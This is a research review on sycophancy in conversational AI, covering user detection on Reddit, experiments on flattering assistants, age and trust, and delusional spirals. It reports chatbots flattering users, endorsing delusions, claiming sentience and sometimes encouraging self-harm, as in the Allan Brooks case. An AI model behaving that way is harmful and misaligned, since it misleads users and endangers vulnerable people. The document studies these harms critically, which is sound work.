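Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied people who had noticed ChatGPT's sycophantic behavior. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users had grown tired of being told that every question was excellent. Others tested ChatGPT, including one who proposed deliberately bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others asked a different model the same question, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they changed how they asked.

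Users can test whether an assistant is too agreeable by proposing an idea they know is bad. This gives them feedback that ordinary use lacks, because they already know what an honest reply would look like. Comparing models is a weaker test, since two models can share a fault. Users generally won't try either test unless they are already suspicious, and the students in Bo and colleagues' study mostly were not.

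Users then responded in very different ways. Many wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, or learned to ask questions that did not reveal the answer they wanted. Some moved to another assistant, and some stopped discussing personal matters with AI altogether. Others just skipped over the compliments. This probably protects them least, because they still see one-sided examples, which did more damage than praise in the number-rule experiment described earlier.

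Distrust can also go too far. One user had been sure that a project would succeed, then realised how much of that confidence came from ChatGPT's flattery. No longer able to tell what was real, the user gave the project up. But the flattery was not evidence either way of the project's quality, so discovering it was no reason to think the project was bad.

But noticing sycophancy did not always lead people to distrust the assistant. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and about 9% expressed serious concern. Those who welcomed it included people dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health, who valued the support. The percentages are rough because they come from counting words on prepared lists. People who post about ChatGPT's behaviour are also unlikely to be typical users, so the study can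 show how people detect sycophancy but not how many do.

### Three weeks of personal advice

Much personal advice has no right answer, unlike puzzles and computer programs. The best evidence on repeated use for such advice is a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it, on subjects the researchers chose because the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The assistants had no memory of earlier conversations.

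The sycophantic assistant did not lose its appeal over time, as it should have if people learn to discount flattery. Throughout the study, it scored higher than the other assistants on the two measures closest to trust: how helpful people found each conversation and how strongly they intended to act on the advice. Its users also felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks, faster than it did with the neutral assistant. No other measure taken after each conversation increased, so the results do not show trust steadily building either.

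When asked at the end how much their assistant had validated and challenged them, these users gave answers that matched its design. People can evidently see that an assistant is supportive without treating this as a reason to doubt it.

The sycophantic assistant also weakened people's preference for asking close friends and family for advice. All groups still had this preference, but it was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among people who used the sycophantic assistant than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted. Statistically, feeling understood accounted for more than half of it, while feeling more certain did not help explain it. This explanation is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly vary how understood people felt.

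People in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others and felt about equally understood by them. However, users of the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the assistant, while the gap for users of the sycophantic assistant was only 0.13 points. These effects are small, and the researchers had planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so that result needs repeating.

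The people in this experiment could not change assistants, which might have hidden some dissatisfaction. In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three kinds of assistant, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. Many users may therefore choose a flattering assistant without believing it gives the best advice. If so, teaching them to doubt its accuracy might not change their choice.

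Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for groups that were more affected. In an experiment with single conversations, frequency of AI use did not change how much more supported people felt by the sycophantic assistant. In the three-week experiment, participants' agreeableness, strength of social ties and prior trust in AI advice did not detectably change the main effects, though the experiment could have missed fairly large differences. Three weeks of separate conversations are also very different from the long, continuous exchanges in which some users have become delusional.

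### When distrust lasts

Distrust seems to last when people learn promptly that an answer was wrong and can tell that the assistant was at fault. The students in Jones and colleagues' study got both kinds of information when they saw the correct answers. The students in Bo and colleagues' study could see that their programs were performing badly but often blamed themselves. People asking for personal advice usually get neither kind of information.

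Even justified distrust can fade. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports that trust in an AI fell after runs of misleading explanations that people had detected and rose after runs of correct ones. Renewed trust is reasonable if the assistant has improved, but an assistant that gives reliable recipes may still flatter users about their quarrels. A user who regains trust in it while cooking might then also trust what it says about a quarrel.

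Wariness based on a general idea of AI, rather than on known errors, may be even weaker. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked another group what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, emotional support mattered far less to people rating an AI than to people rating someone close to them. Yet the sycophantic assistant was good at making people feel supported, and in the three-week experiment its users soon became more willing to ask it for advice. They had learned that it was pleasant to talk to, but that does not show its advice was sound. The conclusion that this wariness is weaker is tentative, because none of these experiments followed initially distrustful people to see how long their distrust lasted.

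People who take personal advice from an assistant rarely get the feedback that would help them learn when to distrust it. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask AI about things they do not already know, that results may arrive late and have many causes, and that some disputes are never settled. A quarrel has most of these problems, and following the advice can also produce what looks like evidence for it. Suppose an assistant tells a user that their sister was being unreasonable, so the user does not call her. If she then stays away, her silence looks like proof that the assistant was right, and the user never finds out how she would have responded to an apology.

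Friends and relatives could provide the correction that a sycophantic assistant doesn't, but a flattered user may be less inclined to ask them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral assistant and then imagine discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18). These were expectations after one conversation. The three-week experiment found no drop in time spent with others, although people could spend as much time with friends as before and still not mention their problems.

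Pretending to be someone else, one of the tests that Reddit users described, could help here. The user could start a new conversation and describe the quarrel as the sister would. If the assistant takes her side too, its earlier support was weak evidence that the user was right, though the user still would not know who was in the wrong.

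## Younger and older adults

Older adults seem to trust AI advice less than younger adults do, despite a common assumption to the contrary. Trust falls with age in most of the studies that measure it. Agreeable AI could still be more dangerous to older adults for other reasons. In a Japanese experiment, older people changed their minds somewhat more than students did after reading a chatbot's arguments, although the two groups trusted AI about equally. But that chatbot argued against their views, and no experiment on sycophancy seems to have included enough older people to show whether it affects them more.

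### Earlier studies that disagree

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier comparisons of younger and older people's trust in machines. It reports that the younger group trusted the machine more in two of them and less in the other five. The table below includes the ages it gives for each study.

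| Technology | Younger group | Older group | Who trusted it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants | 13–24 | 40–60 | Younger |
| Chatbots that store personal data | 18–34 | 45 and over | Younger |
| Customer service chatbot | 17–28 | 29–39 | Older |
| Virtual assistant that shows emotion | Average 24 | Average 66 | Older |
| Virtual clinician | Average 18 | Average 72 | Older |
| Automation in banking, health and other fields | Average 19 | Average 71 | Older |
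| Self-driving cars | 18–51 | 65–87 | Neither overall |

The studies disagree partly because they define "older" differently. The older group in the customer service study would have belonged to the younger group in the study of self-driving cars. The studies also asked about different kinds of trust, and someone may let a chatbot store their data without believing what it tells them.

Cohn and colleagues count the car study among the five, but its age groups did not differ in overall trust. The younger group lost more trust when the car failed. If the same is true of chatbots, older people might be slower to withdraw trust from one that misled them, however much they trusted it at first.

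Cohn and colleagues compared 1,485 American adults from four generations. Participants submitted 20 ready-made questions about cooking, careers, travel, illnesses and medicines to what looked like an AI system. They rated each answer and then the system as a whole.

Gen Z (aged 18–26) found the system less trustworthy than average, Gen X (43–57) found it more trustworthy, and Baby Boomers (58–77) were close to the average, so trust did not rise or fall steadily with age. The youngest and oldest generations both rated the individual answers less accurate than the two generations in between did. All the answers were correct, so these low ratings were undeserved, and the study can't show which generation is better at spotting a bad answer.

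Participants also said whether the system was honest, unbiased, knowledgeable and acting in the user's interest, which comes closer to moral trust. Older people agreed with slightly more of these statements, by 0.06 of a statement for each standard deviation of age. The four answers were only loosely related, so their total may not measure a single kind of trust. If the pattern is real, Baby Boomers doubt an AI's answers more than middle-aged people do but doubt its motives less, and doubts about motives may matter more for flattery.

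Older participants were more likely than younger ones to say they would check answers about health and medicines elsewhere, but less likely to say so about cooking, travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues did not ask about personal conflicts, so it is unclear whether older people would be more or less likely than younger ones to check advice about a quarrel.

The study did vary something that affects trust by having a synthetic voice read the answers to a randomly chosen half of the participants, who also saw the text. The voice made the answers seem slightly more accurate, about equally in every generation.

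### Trust in AI advice usually falls with age

Cerino, Felts and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence as a Source of Advice*, surveyed 1,008 Americans aged 18 to 96 and found that average trust fell with age. Among people aged 60 and over, 36% considered AI a valid source of advice, and about 35% did not trust it at all to give good advice. Only 28% had used it. These findings are preliminary and cover what people say about AI advice rather than what they do with it.

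*Algorithm, expert, or both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2025) suggests that behaviour follows the same pattern. The researchers paid 216 people in the UK for correctly judging whether patients had heart disease and whether home football teams had won their matches. Participants saw an AI's answer only when it differed from their own, and they switched to it 45% of the time. The chance of switching fell by 0.36 percentage points for each year of age, which would add up to about 14 points over 40 years. But the average participant was 34, so applying this figure to people in their seventies would be a guess.

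The AI was right in 62% of these disagreements, so sticking with their own answer usually cost participants money. Kornowicz and Thommes measured attitudes to AI afterwards. The age difference remained after they adjusted for these attitudes, which did not detectably predict switching.

Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, found a much smaller decline with age among 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants read about uses of algorithms, such as recommending restaurants or selecting job candidates, and rated how likely they were to trust and recommend the algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 5, ratings fell by about 0.006 points per year of age, or a quarter of a point over 40 years. They rose by 0.55 points with each extra point of familiarity with AI and algorithms, measured on a scale of the same length. The participants'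 average age was 26, so this study also provides little evidence about old age.

In *When AI Persuades*, people aged 18–24 trusted misleading explanations 0.14 points less than accurate ones on a seven-point scale, while the small group aged 65 and over trusted them 1.07 points less.

The steepest decline in trust with age appears in a Polish survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026), of 1,044 adults recruited mostly through Instagram. Among the 880 who had used AI for health questions, average trust was 4.21 out of 5 at ages 25–34, 2.91 at 35–44 and 1.76 at 65 and over.

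The last figure comes from only 33 people aged 65 and over. This age group made up 4.6% of the sample but makes up about a quarter of Polish adults, and older people who answer surveys on Instagram may not be typical of their age group. The correlation between age and trust was −0.76, which is unusually strong for a single survey question and much stronger than the slight trend in the 20-country study. Wójcik and colleagues checked the answers for signs of copying and found only one identical pair, but could not rule out automated or repeat responses. The survey supports the claim that trust falls with age, but its averages are not reliable estimates for Poland.

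The survey also asked AI users whether they had ever skipped a doctor's visit because an AI suggested they did not need one. The odds of skipping one were 1.9 times as high for each extra point of trust, while age had no clear effect of its own. The results were similar for changing diet, medication or other health behaviour without first asking a doctor. Trust was therefore a better predictor of reported behaviour than age. But the survey measured trust and behaviour at the same time, so people who skipped a visit and came to no harm may have trusted AI more as a result. The analysis of skipped visits included only 15 people aged 65 and over, two of whom had skipped one, so it could easily have missed an effect of old age.

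### When a chatbot argues back

These studies mostly measured what people think of AI, but *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a chatbot changed people's minds. The researchers tested 56 university students aged 19–28 and 74 adults aged 65–83 in Japan, using two well-known moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch sends the trolley towards one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the five will survive only if someone pushes a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

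Participants rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save five, and said how confident they were and how difficult they found the judgement. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud and judged again. Tamura and colleagues had prepared an argument for each side of each dilemma so that every participant could see one they disagreed with. The arguments gave reasons from five perspectives and avoided emotional appeals.

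| | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed sides in the switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Changed sides in the footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |
| Had used a language model before | 84% | 12% |
| Trust in the benefits of AI (out of 35) | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| Confidence in first answer, switch dilemma (out of 5) | 2.9 | 3.7 |

Across both dilemmas, the age difference in changing sides fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). Older participants moved significantly further along the scale than students in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

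The older group's confidence makes this more surprising, because confident people were generally less likely to change sides. Older people's odds of changing sides in the switch dilemma were about 2.1 times those of students, based on the percentages in the table. After Tamura and colleagues adjusted for confidence, difficulty, cognitive scores, trust and prior use of language models, the ratio rose to 4.6. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 15, so age seems to matter here, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

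In both dilemmas, people who found the choice difficult were also more likely to change sides. Less confident people were more likely to do so in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, the odds of changing sides fell by almost half with each additional ten points on an IQ test. Older adults who changed sides in that dilemma had scored lower on nine of the test's ten parts than those who did not, while students showed no such difference. Tamura and colleagues suggest that some older people used the chatbot's argument to avoid the effort of reasoning through a hard problem, which psychologists call cognitive offloading.

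Neither trust in AI nor prior use of language models predicted who changed sides. This does not rule out an effect of trust. The questionnaire asked about AI in general, and participants filled it in after seeing the arguments. The estimate for the switch dilemma is also imprecise, so someone one standard deviation more trusting than average could have anywhere from slightly lower odds of changing sides to about twice the odds.

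The age difference may have other causes. Nearly nine in ten of the older adults had never used a language model, and the novelty of watching one write a fluent argument may have impressed them. An experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer before showing them the objection, which may have made some feel that they ought to reconsider. Most participants had approved of pulling the switch, so most read an argument that stressed moral rules against killing. Earlier research suggests that older adults give such rules more weight, so the argument may have suited their values better.

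Everyone in the experiment saw a counterargument from a chatbot, so the results don't show how many people would have changed their answer because they were asked twice, or how many would have been persuaded by the same argument from a person.

### What this implies about flattery

A sycophantic chatbot would have told every participant that their first answer was right instead of offering a counterargument, so the experiment cannot show whether older people are easier to flatter. But it does suggest what they might lose if an assistant never challenges them.

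In the switch dilemma, the objection led a larger share of older people than of students to change sides, so a flattering assistant that left it out would prevent more changes of mind in the older group. This resembles the loss from missing correction described earlier, except that the trolley dilemmas have no agreed answer, so changing sides was not necessarily an improvement. If the objections were bad, the people most ready to reconsider would benefit most from an assistant that didn't raise them.

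The experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts provide more direct evidence because they tested whether age changed the effects of flattery. They found no detectable difference by age in how much flattery affected participants' sense of being in the right or their willingness to repair the relationship. In the style experiment, flattery seemed to raise moral trust less among older participants. The increase shrank by 0.026 points per year of age, so it would be about one point smaller at 65 than at 25, a difference larger than the average increase. Older participants also seemed less inclined to return to a flattering assistant. Neither result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of traits tested, and neither appeared in the live chats.

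The live-chat experiment was too small to settle whether age matters. Judging by the published standard errors, it could reliably have detected an age difference only if flattery's effect on people's sense of being in the right changed by about 1.1 points between the ages of 25 and 65, slightly more than the average effect. The experiment could therefore have missed an age difference even if flattery had little effect on 65-year-olds, or twice its average effect.

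Whether or not they were flattered, older people were slightly more willing than younger people to repair the relationship in the imaginary conflicts, but slightly less willing in their own.

An experiment comparing the two age groups could detect an age difference half as large as the average effect with about 1,200 people. This estimate uses the earlier calculation for trusting and sceptical users, and assumes that the average effect is about one point, as in the live chats, and that half the participants are over 65.

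In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) studied how older adults respond to an agreeable manner, which is not the same as sycophancy. They showed 140 older people illustrated scenes in which a home voice assistant gives an elderly man reminders and emergency alerts and explains its reasons. Some participants heard a warm assistant say that it thought a reminder "might be helpful", while others heard a blunt one tell him to take the rubbish out now. People rated the warm version more favourably, although both gave the same facts. But the warm assistant did not endorse anyone's mistaken opinion, and the study had no younger group. In the style experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone did not change how much flattery affected people's judgement, so liking politeness is weak evidence that someone is susceptible to sycophancy.

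### What else differs between younger and older people

Even a clear age difference in one of these studies would be hard to interpret, because age is related to many other things.

One of them is generation. In a single survey, everyone aged 70 was born at about the same time, so the results can't show whether people grow more sceptical with age or whether that generation has always been more sceptical. Cohn and colleagues tested whether exact age or generation fitted their data better. Generation fitted better for overall trustworthiness, and exact age fitted better for the ratings of honesty and good intentions. But this shows only whether trust changes in steps or smoothly, and ageing or generation could produce either pattern. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years to tell which is responsible. If the difference is generational, the trusting 30-year-olds in the Polish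 survey may still be trusting at 70.

Experience matters partly because people who never use a chatbot receive no flattery from one. To use invented numbers, suppose that 75% of younger people and 30% of older people use chatbots, and that all users receive the same amount of flattery. The flattery would have to harm each older user 2.5 times as much as each younger user for the average harm per person to be equal in the two groups. Older people would lose this protection as more of them took up chatbots. New users might at first be unfamiliar with how chatbots behave, but they would not necessarily trust them. In the Polish survey, average trust among people aged 65 and over was 1.79, and it was 1.76 among those who had used AI for health questions.

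Cognitive decline is a more plausible reason for greater susceptibility, but it affects people very unevenly. The Japanese experiment used IQ scores that compare people with others of their own age. In the footbridge dilemma, these scores predicted who changed sides, but being in the older group did not. If that pattern holds for flattery, the people most at risk would be those who find a problem hard to think through, which would exclude many older people. The older participants had above-average scores and no history of dementia, so the experiment may understate the risk to people with serious cognitive decline.

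Older people are more likely to take several medicines, so an assistant that wrongly endorsed a plan to stop one could do them more harm. Cohn and colleagues suggest that taking more medicines may also explain why older participants were more likely to say they would check answers about medicines. This caution would partly offset the risk of more serious harm.

None of these age comparisons reports results for loneliness, a common reason for worrying about older users. Someone who lives alone may have nobody to explain the other side of a family quarrel, but this is also true of some young people, and many older people have close families. In the three-week experiment described earlier, the strength of people's social ties did not detectably change the main effects of sycophancy.

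### Age as a stand-in for trust

Researchers and companies usually know a user's age more readily than how much the user trusts AI, but age is a poor proxy for trust because the two don't have a strong and consistent relationship. Trust fell steeply with age in the Polish survey and only slightly in the 20-country study. It was about the same in both age groups in Japan, and in the study by Cohn and colleagues it was lowest among the youngest adults.

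Age and trust also predict different things. Older people in the UK experiment were less likely to follow the AI's advice, but their attitudes to AI did not explain why. In the Polish survey, trust predicted who had skipped a doctor's visit, but age did not clearly predict this. In the Japanese experiment, age predicted who changed sides in the switch dilemma, while trust did not detectably predict who changed sides in either dilemma. A study that recorded only age would therefore not show whether trust caused an effect.

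Using age to decide whom to protect could also pick the wrong people. In the Polish sample, a rule that treated everyone over 65 as a high-trust user would have selected the least trusting age group and missed the 25–34-year-olds, who trusted AI most.

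## Delusional conversations and other severe cases

The experiments described so far mostly report average effects, which can hide rare but severe harm. Suppose a flattering assistant does one unit of harm to every user, and a further 100,000 units to one user in 100,000, whom it draws into a delusion that leads them to lose their job or their life. These rare cases would account for half of all the harm. But a study of 800 users would have a 99% chance of including none of them, so its researchers would probably find only the small harm done to everyone.

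Finding no severe cases in a study is also weak evidence that none occur. If a study of n people finds no cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. About 340 people used the sycophantic assistant in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Even if none of them had become delusional, the true rate could plausibly have been nearly 1 in 100.

Researchers cannot ethically try to make people delusional, so the evidence on severe harm comes mainly from people who have already suffered it and from counts across very large numbers of users. Hardly any of it measures trust directly.

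### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some answered a survey the researchers advertised, journalists referred others, and the rest came through a support group called the Human Line Project. According to Chandra and colleagues, the group had documented almost 300 cases of chatbot users becoming highly confident in outlandish beliefs. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

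The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. That was too many to read closely, so the researchers had another language model check every message for 28 kinds of behaviour. They judged a sample of 560 messages themselves, about 20 for each behaviour. The table covers four of these behaviours. It shows how often the model found each one in the chatbots' messages, averaged across participants, and how many of the model's positive findings in the sample the researchers agreed with.

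| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Said the user or their ideas had grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The figure for grand significance is probably much too high. If only 4 in 13 findings were right, the true share would be nearer 12%. The figure for delusions is more reliable, though the model also missed some. Users endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their own messages, about half as often as the chatbots did. But chatbot messages are usually longer, so they have more room for such statements.

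In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that any of this behaviour caused the delusions. Affirmation is also common in ordinary conversations. ChatGPT affirmed users in 87% of the lottery-prize chats described earlier. To find out what was different about these 19 people, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who stayed well. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Moore as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals, which is about as much as the logs support.

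Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to study who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. The model predicted users' messages much better when it included chatbots' influence on users than when chatbots could only echo them. Users had a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots' influence on users was weaker but took nearly twice as many turns to fade by half.

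Over whole conversations, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. A chatbot that stays consistent with its own mistakes could therefore keep a false belief going even when the user has doubts.

The chatbot's messages could predict the user's without causing them. If a user was becoming ill during a long conversation, both sides might talk more and more about the delusion. The problem seems to persist in newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested recent chatbots on conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of those spirals.

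### How one user's trust grew

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, first used ChatGPT for everyday matters. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, he asked whether his dog would die after eating shepherd's pie and sought advice during his divorce. "I always felt like it was right," he said. "The trust level I had with it grew."

A question about pi led Brooks and ChatGPT to discuss mathematics and physics. When Brooks doubted current methods of modelling the world, ChatGPT called his observation "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considered this the turning point. Fortune (2025) reports that over 300 hours and more than a million words, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new formula and that the world's technological infrastructure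 was in danger. He had no history of mental illness.

Brooks had doubts. Toronto Life reports that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy, and it told him he was not. He also sent screenshots to four old friends, whose enthusiasm encouraged him. After about three weeks, he came out of the delusion with the help of Gemini, Google's chatbot.

By this account, Brooks trusted the assistant before the delusion began, and he had built that trust on very different questions from the ones that led to harm. An owner soon learns whether a food has harmed a dog, but a new theory of mathematics is much harder to check. Brooks did have doubts, but they did not protect him because he took them to the assistant that had caused them. However, he described his growing trust after he knew the outcome, and he has since sued OpenAI. The flattery may also have increased his trust once the discussion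 of mathematics began.

### Earlier illness and isolation

A larger collection of cases shows how varied these users are. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project had gathered between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the people affected, and the rest from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide.

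About 32% of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but this is probably too low because the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses. Only 9% of their reports mentioned one, compared with 55% of first-hand reports. Earlier psychotic illness was much rarer, at 8% even in the first-hand reports. The published cases listed in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) are similarly mixed. One man had previously had a drug-induced psychosis and was hardly sleeping, while other cases mention no earlier vulnerability.

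Isolation appeared in 57% of Morrin and colleagues' reports, but they counted it as a consequence of the episode. Some people may also have been isolated beforehand, since companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot.

These reports cannot show how common such harm is, because they came only from people who wanted to report it. They may also include some of the 19 people in the chat-log study. When people gave a date for the harm, it had usually begun between April and September 2025. This timing fits the April release of the overly agreeable ChatGPT update, but more people were also using chatbots by then.

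### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentages of users who show signs of severe distress in a given week. The last column of the table applies those percentages to 800 million weekly users, a figure that Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist, says OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
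|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The percentages date from October 2025, and OpenAI has changed its models since. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by early 2026, so the same rate would mean about 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania.

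False alarms could account for much of this, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose the true rate of psychosis or mania is 0.03%, and OpenAI's system catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 0.043% of everyone else. It would then report a rate of 0.07%, and about six in ten of the people it flagged would have neither condition.

The percentages also include people who would have been ill or suicidal without ChatGPT. Separating them from people whom ChatGPT made worse would require an experiment that compares groups. Detecting a doubling of the rate from 0.07% to 0.14% would take about 34,000 people in each group, many times more than in any experiment described so far.

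### Deference and distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published figures that bear more directly on trust. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a user forms false beliefs, makes moral judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

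About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a supposed plot against them. This happened most often through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright invention. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

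The researchers also rated four features of users that might make harm more likely:

- **Vulnerability**, such as a mental health crisis or a major loss. It was severe in about 1 conversation in 300.
- **Reliance**, meaning difficulty functioning without the assistant. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user seemed to have lost all other support, but most users still had some.
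- **Attachment**, such as treating the assistant as a partner or closest friend.
- **Authority projection**, meaning treating the assistant's judgement as superior to one's own. Severe cases were much rarer than severe vulnerability.

The more strongly users showed any of these, the more often the conversation had the potential to disempower them, and the more often that potential seemed to have turned into actual harm. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with actual harm. Authority projection, whose typical signs include telling the assistant "you know better than me", is close to extreme trust, so the study offers some support for the idea that trusting users suffer more of the severe harm.

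That support is weaker than it looks. The ratings overlap. If a user says they trust only the assistant's ethical guidance, the remark counts both as handing over their moral judgement and as a sign of authority projection. Users who write a lot about themselves also reveal more of both their deference and their regrets. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user was deferential from the start or became so after weeks of validation.

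In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it, for instance by sending a former partner a message it had written. Users apparently object when they notice the harm, and people who have come to believe something false usually don't notice it.

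### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They did not vary flattery. Because everyone used a chatbot, the study also cannot show how using one affects people compared with not using one.

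The randomly assigned conditions had small effects. People who used either voice finished slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. Those assigned personal topics finished slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. These results compare people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, which is a weakness because the voices made people talk for longer. If longer use increases dependence, this comparison leaves out that part of the voices' effect.

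The findings on heavy use and trust are correlations. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were becoming lonely and dependent may have used ChatGPT more. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it (coefficient 0.13), even after Fang and colleagues controlled for their dependence after the first week.

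But the researchers asked about trust only at the end, so the result doesn't show that people who were trusting at the start became dependent. Four weeks of use could have produced both the trust and the dependence.

It also provides little evidence about cases like Brooks's. The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28 minutes. If Brooks's 300 hours fell within his three weeks of delusion, he averaged about 14 hours a day.

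### Whether trust comes first

Some trust probably precedes these episodes. Besides Brooks, one user in the chat-log study began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the third of people who said how long they had used chatbots had typically done so for a year. But hundreds of millions of people come to trust a chatbot with everyday questions, and very few become delusional. Ordinary trust may make a delusion possible, but it can't explain why only some users develop one.

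There is better evidence that these conversations also increase trust. In the randomised experiments on personal conflicts, people were more trusting after a single flattering conversation than after a critical one. Weeks of being compared to Einstein, as one user in the chat logs was, could plausibly have a larger effect. Extreme trust late in an episode is therefore a poor guide to how trusting the person was when it began.

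Illness could produce both a user's trust in a chatbot and their delusion. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, feel certain of grand ideas and welcome anyone who agrees, so they might talk to a chatbot all night and trust it completely. They might have become delusional without it, though perhaps less severely or about something else. Isolation could also contribute to both, since a person with nobody to talk to has more reason to rely on a chatbot and nobody to contradict it. Delusion can in turn isolate the user, as friends and relatives lose patience or the user stops listening to them.

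Most likely, useful answers build ordinary trust, flattery increases it, and illness, isolation or long hours of use help determine who is seriously harmed. Only the effect of flattery on trust is supported by randomized experiments. It is still unknown whether people who start out more trusting are at greater risk, and even a large difference in risk would do little to predict whether any one person will be harmed. For example, if 1 in 10,000 users were severely harmed and all of them were among the most trusting 30%, about 1 in 3,000 of those trusting users would be harmed.

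At that rate, researchers who measured trust beforehand would have to follow 100,000 people to see about ten cases. An easier method would be to compare the earliest conversations of people who later came to harm with those of equally heavy users who did not. If the people who came to harm already deferred more to the chatbot before it began to flatter them, that would be evidence that trust came first.

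## Measures applied to everyone: less agreeable assistants, warning labels and lessons

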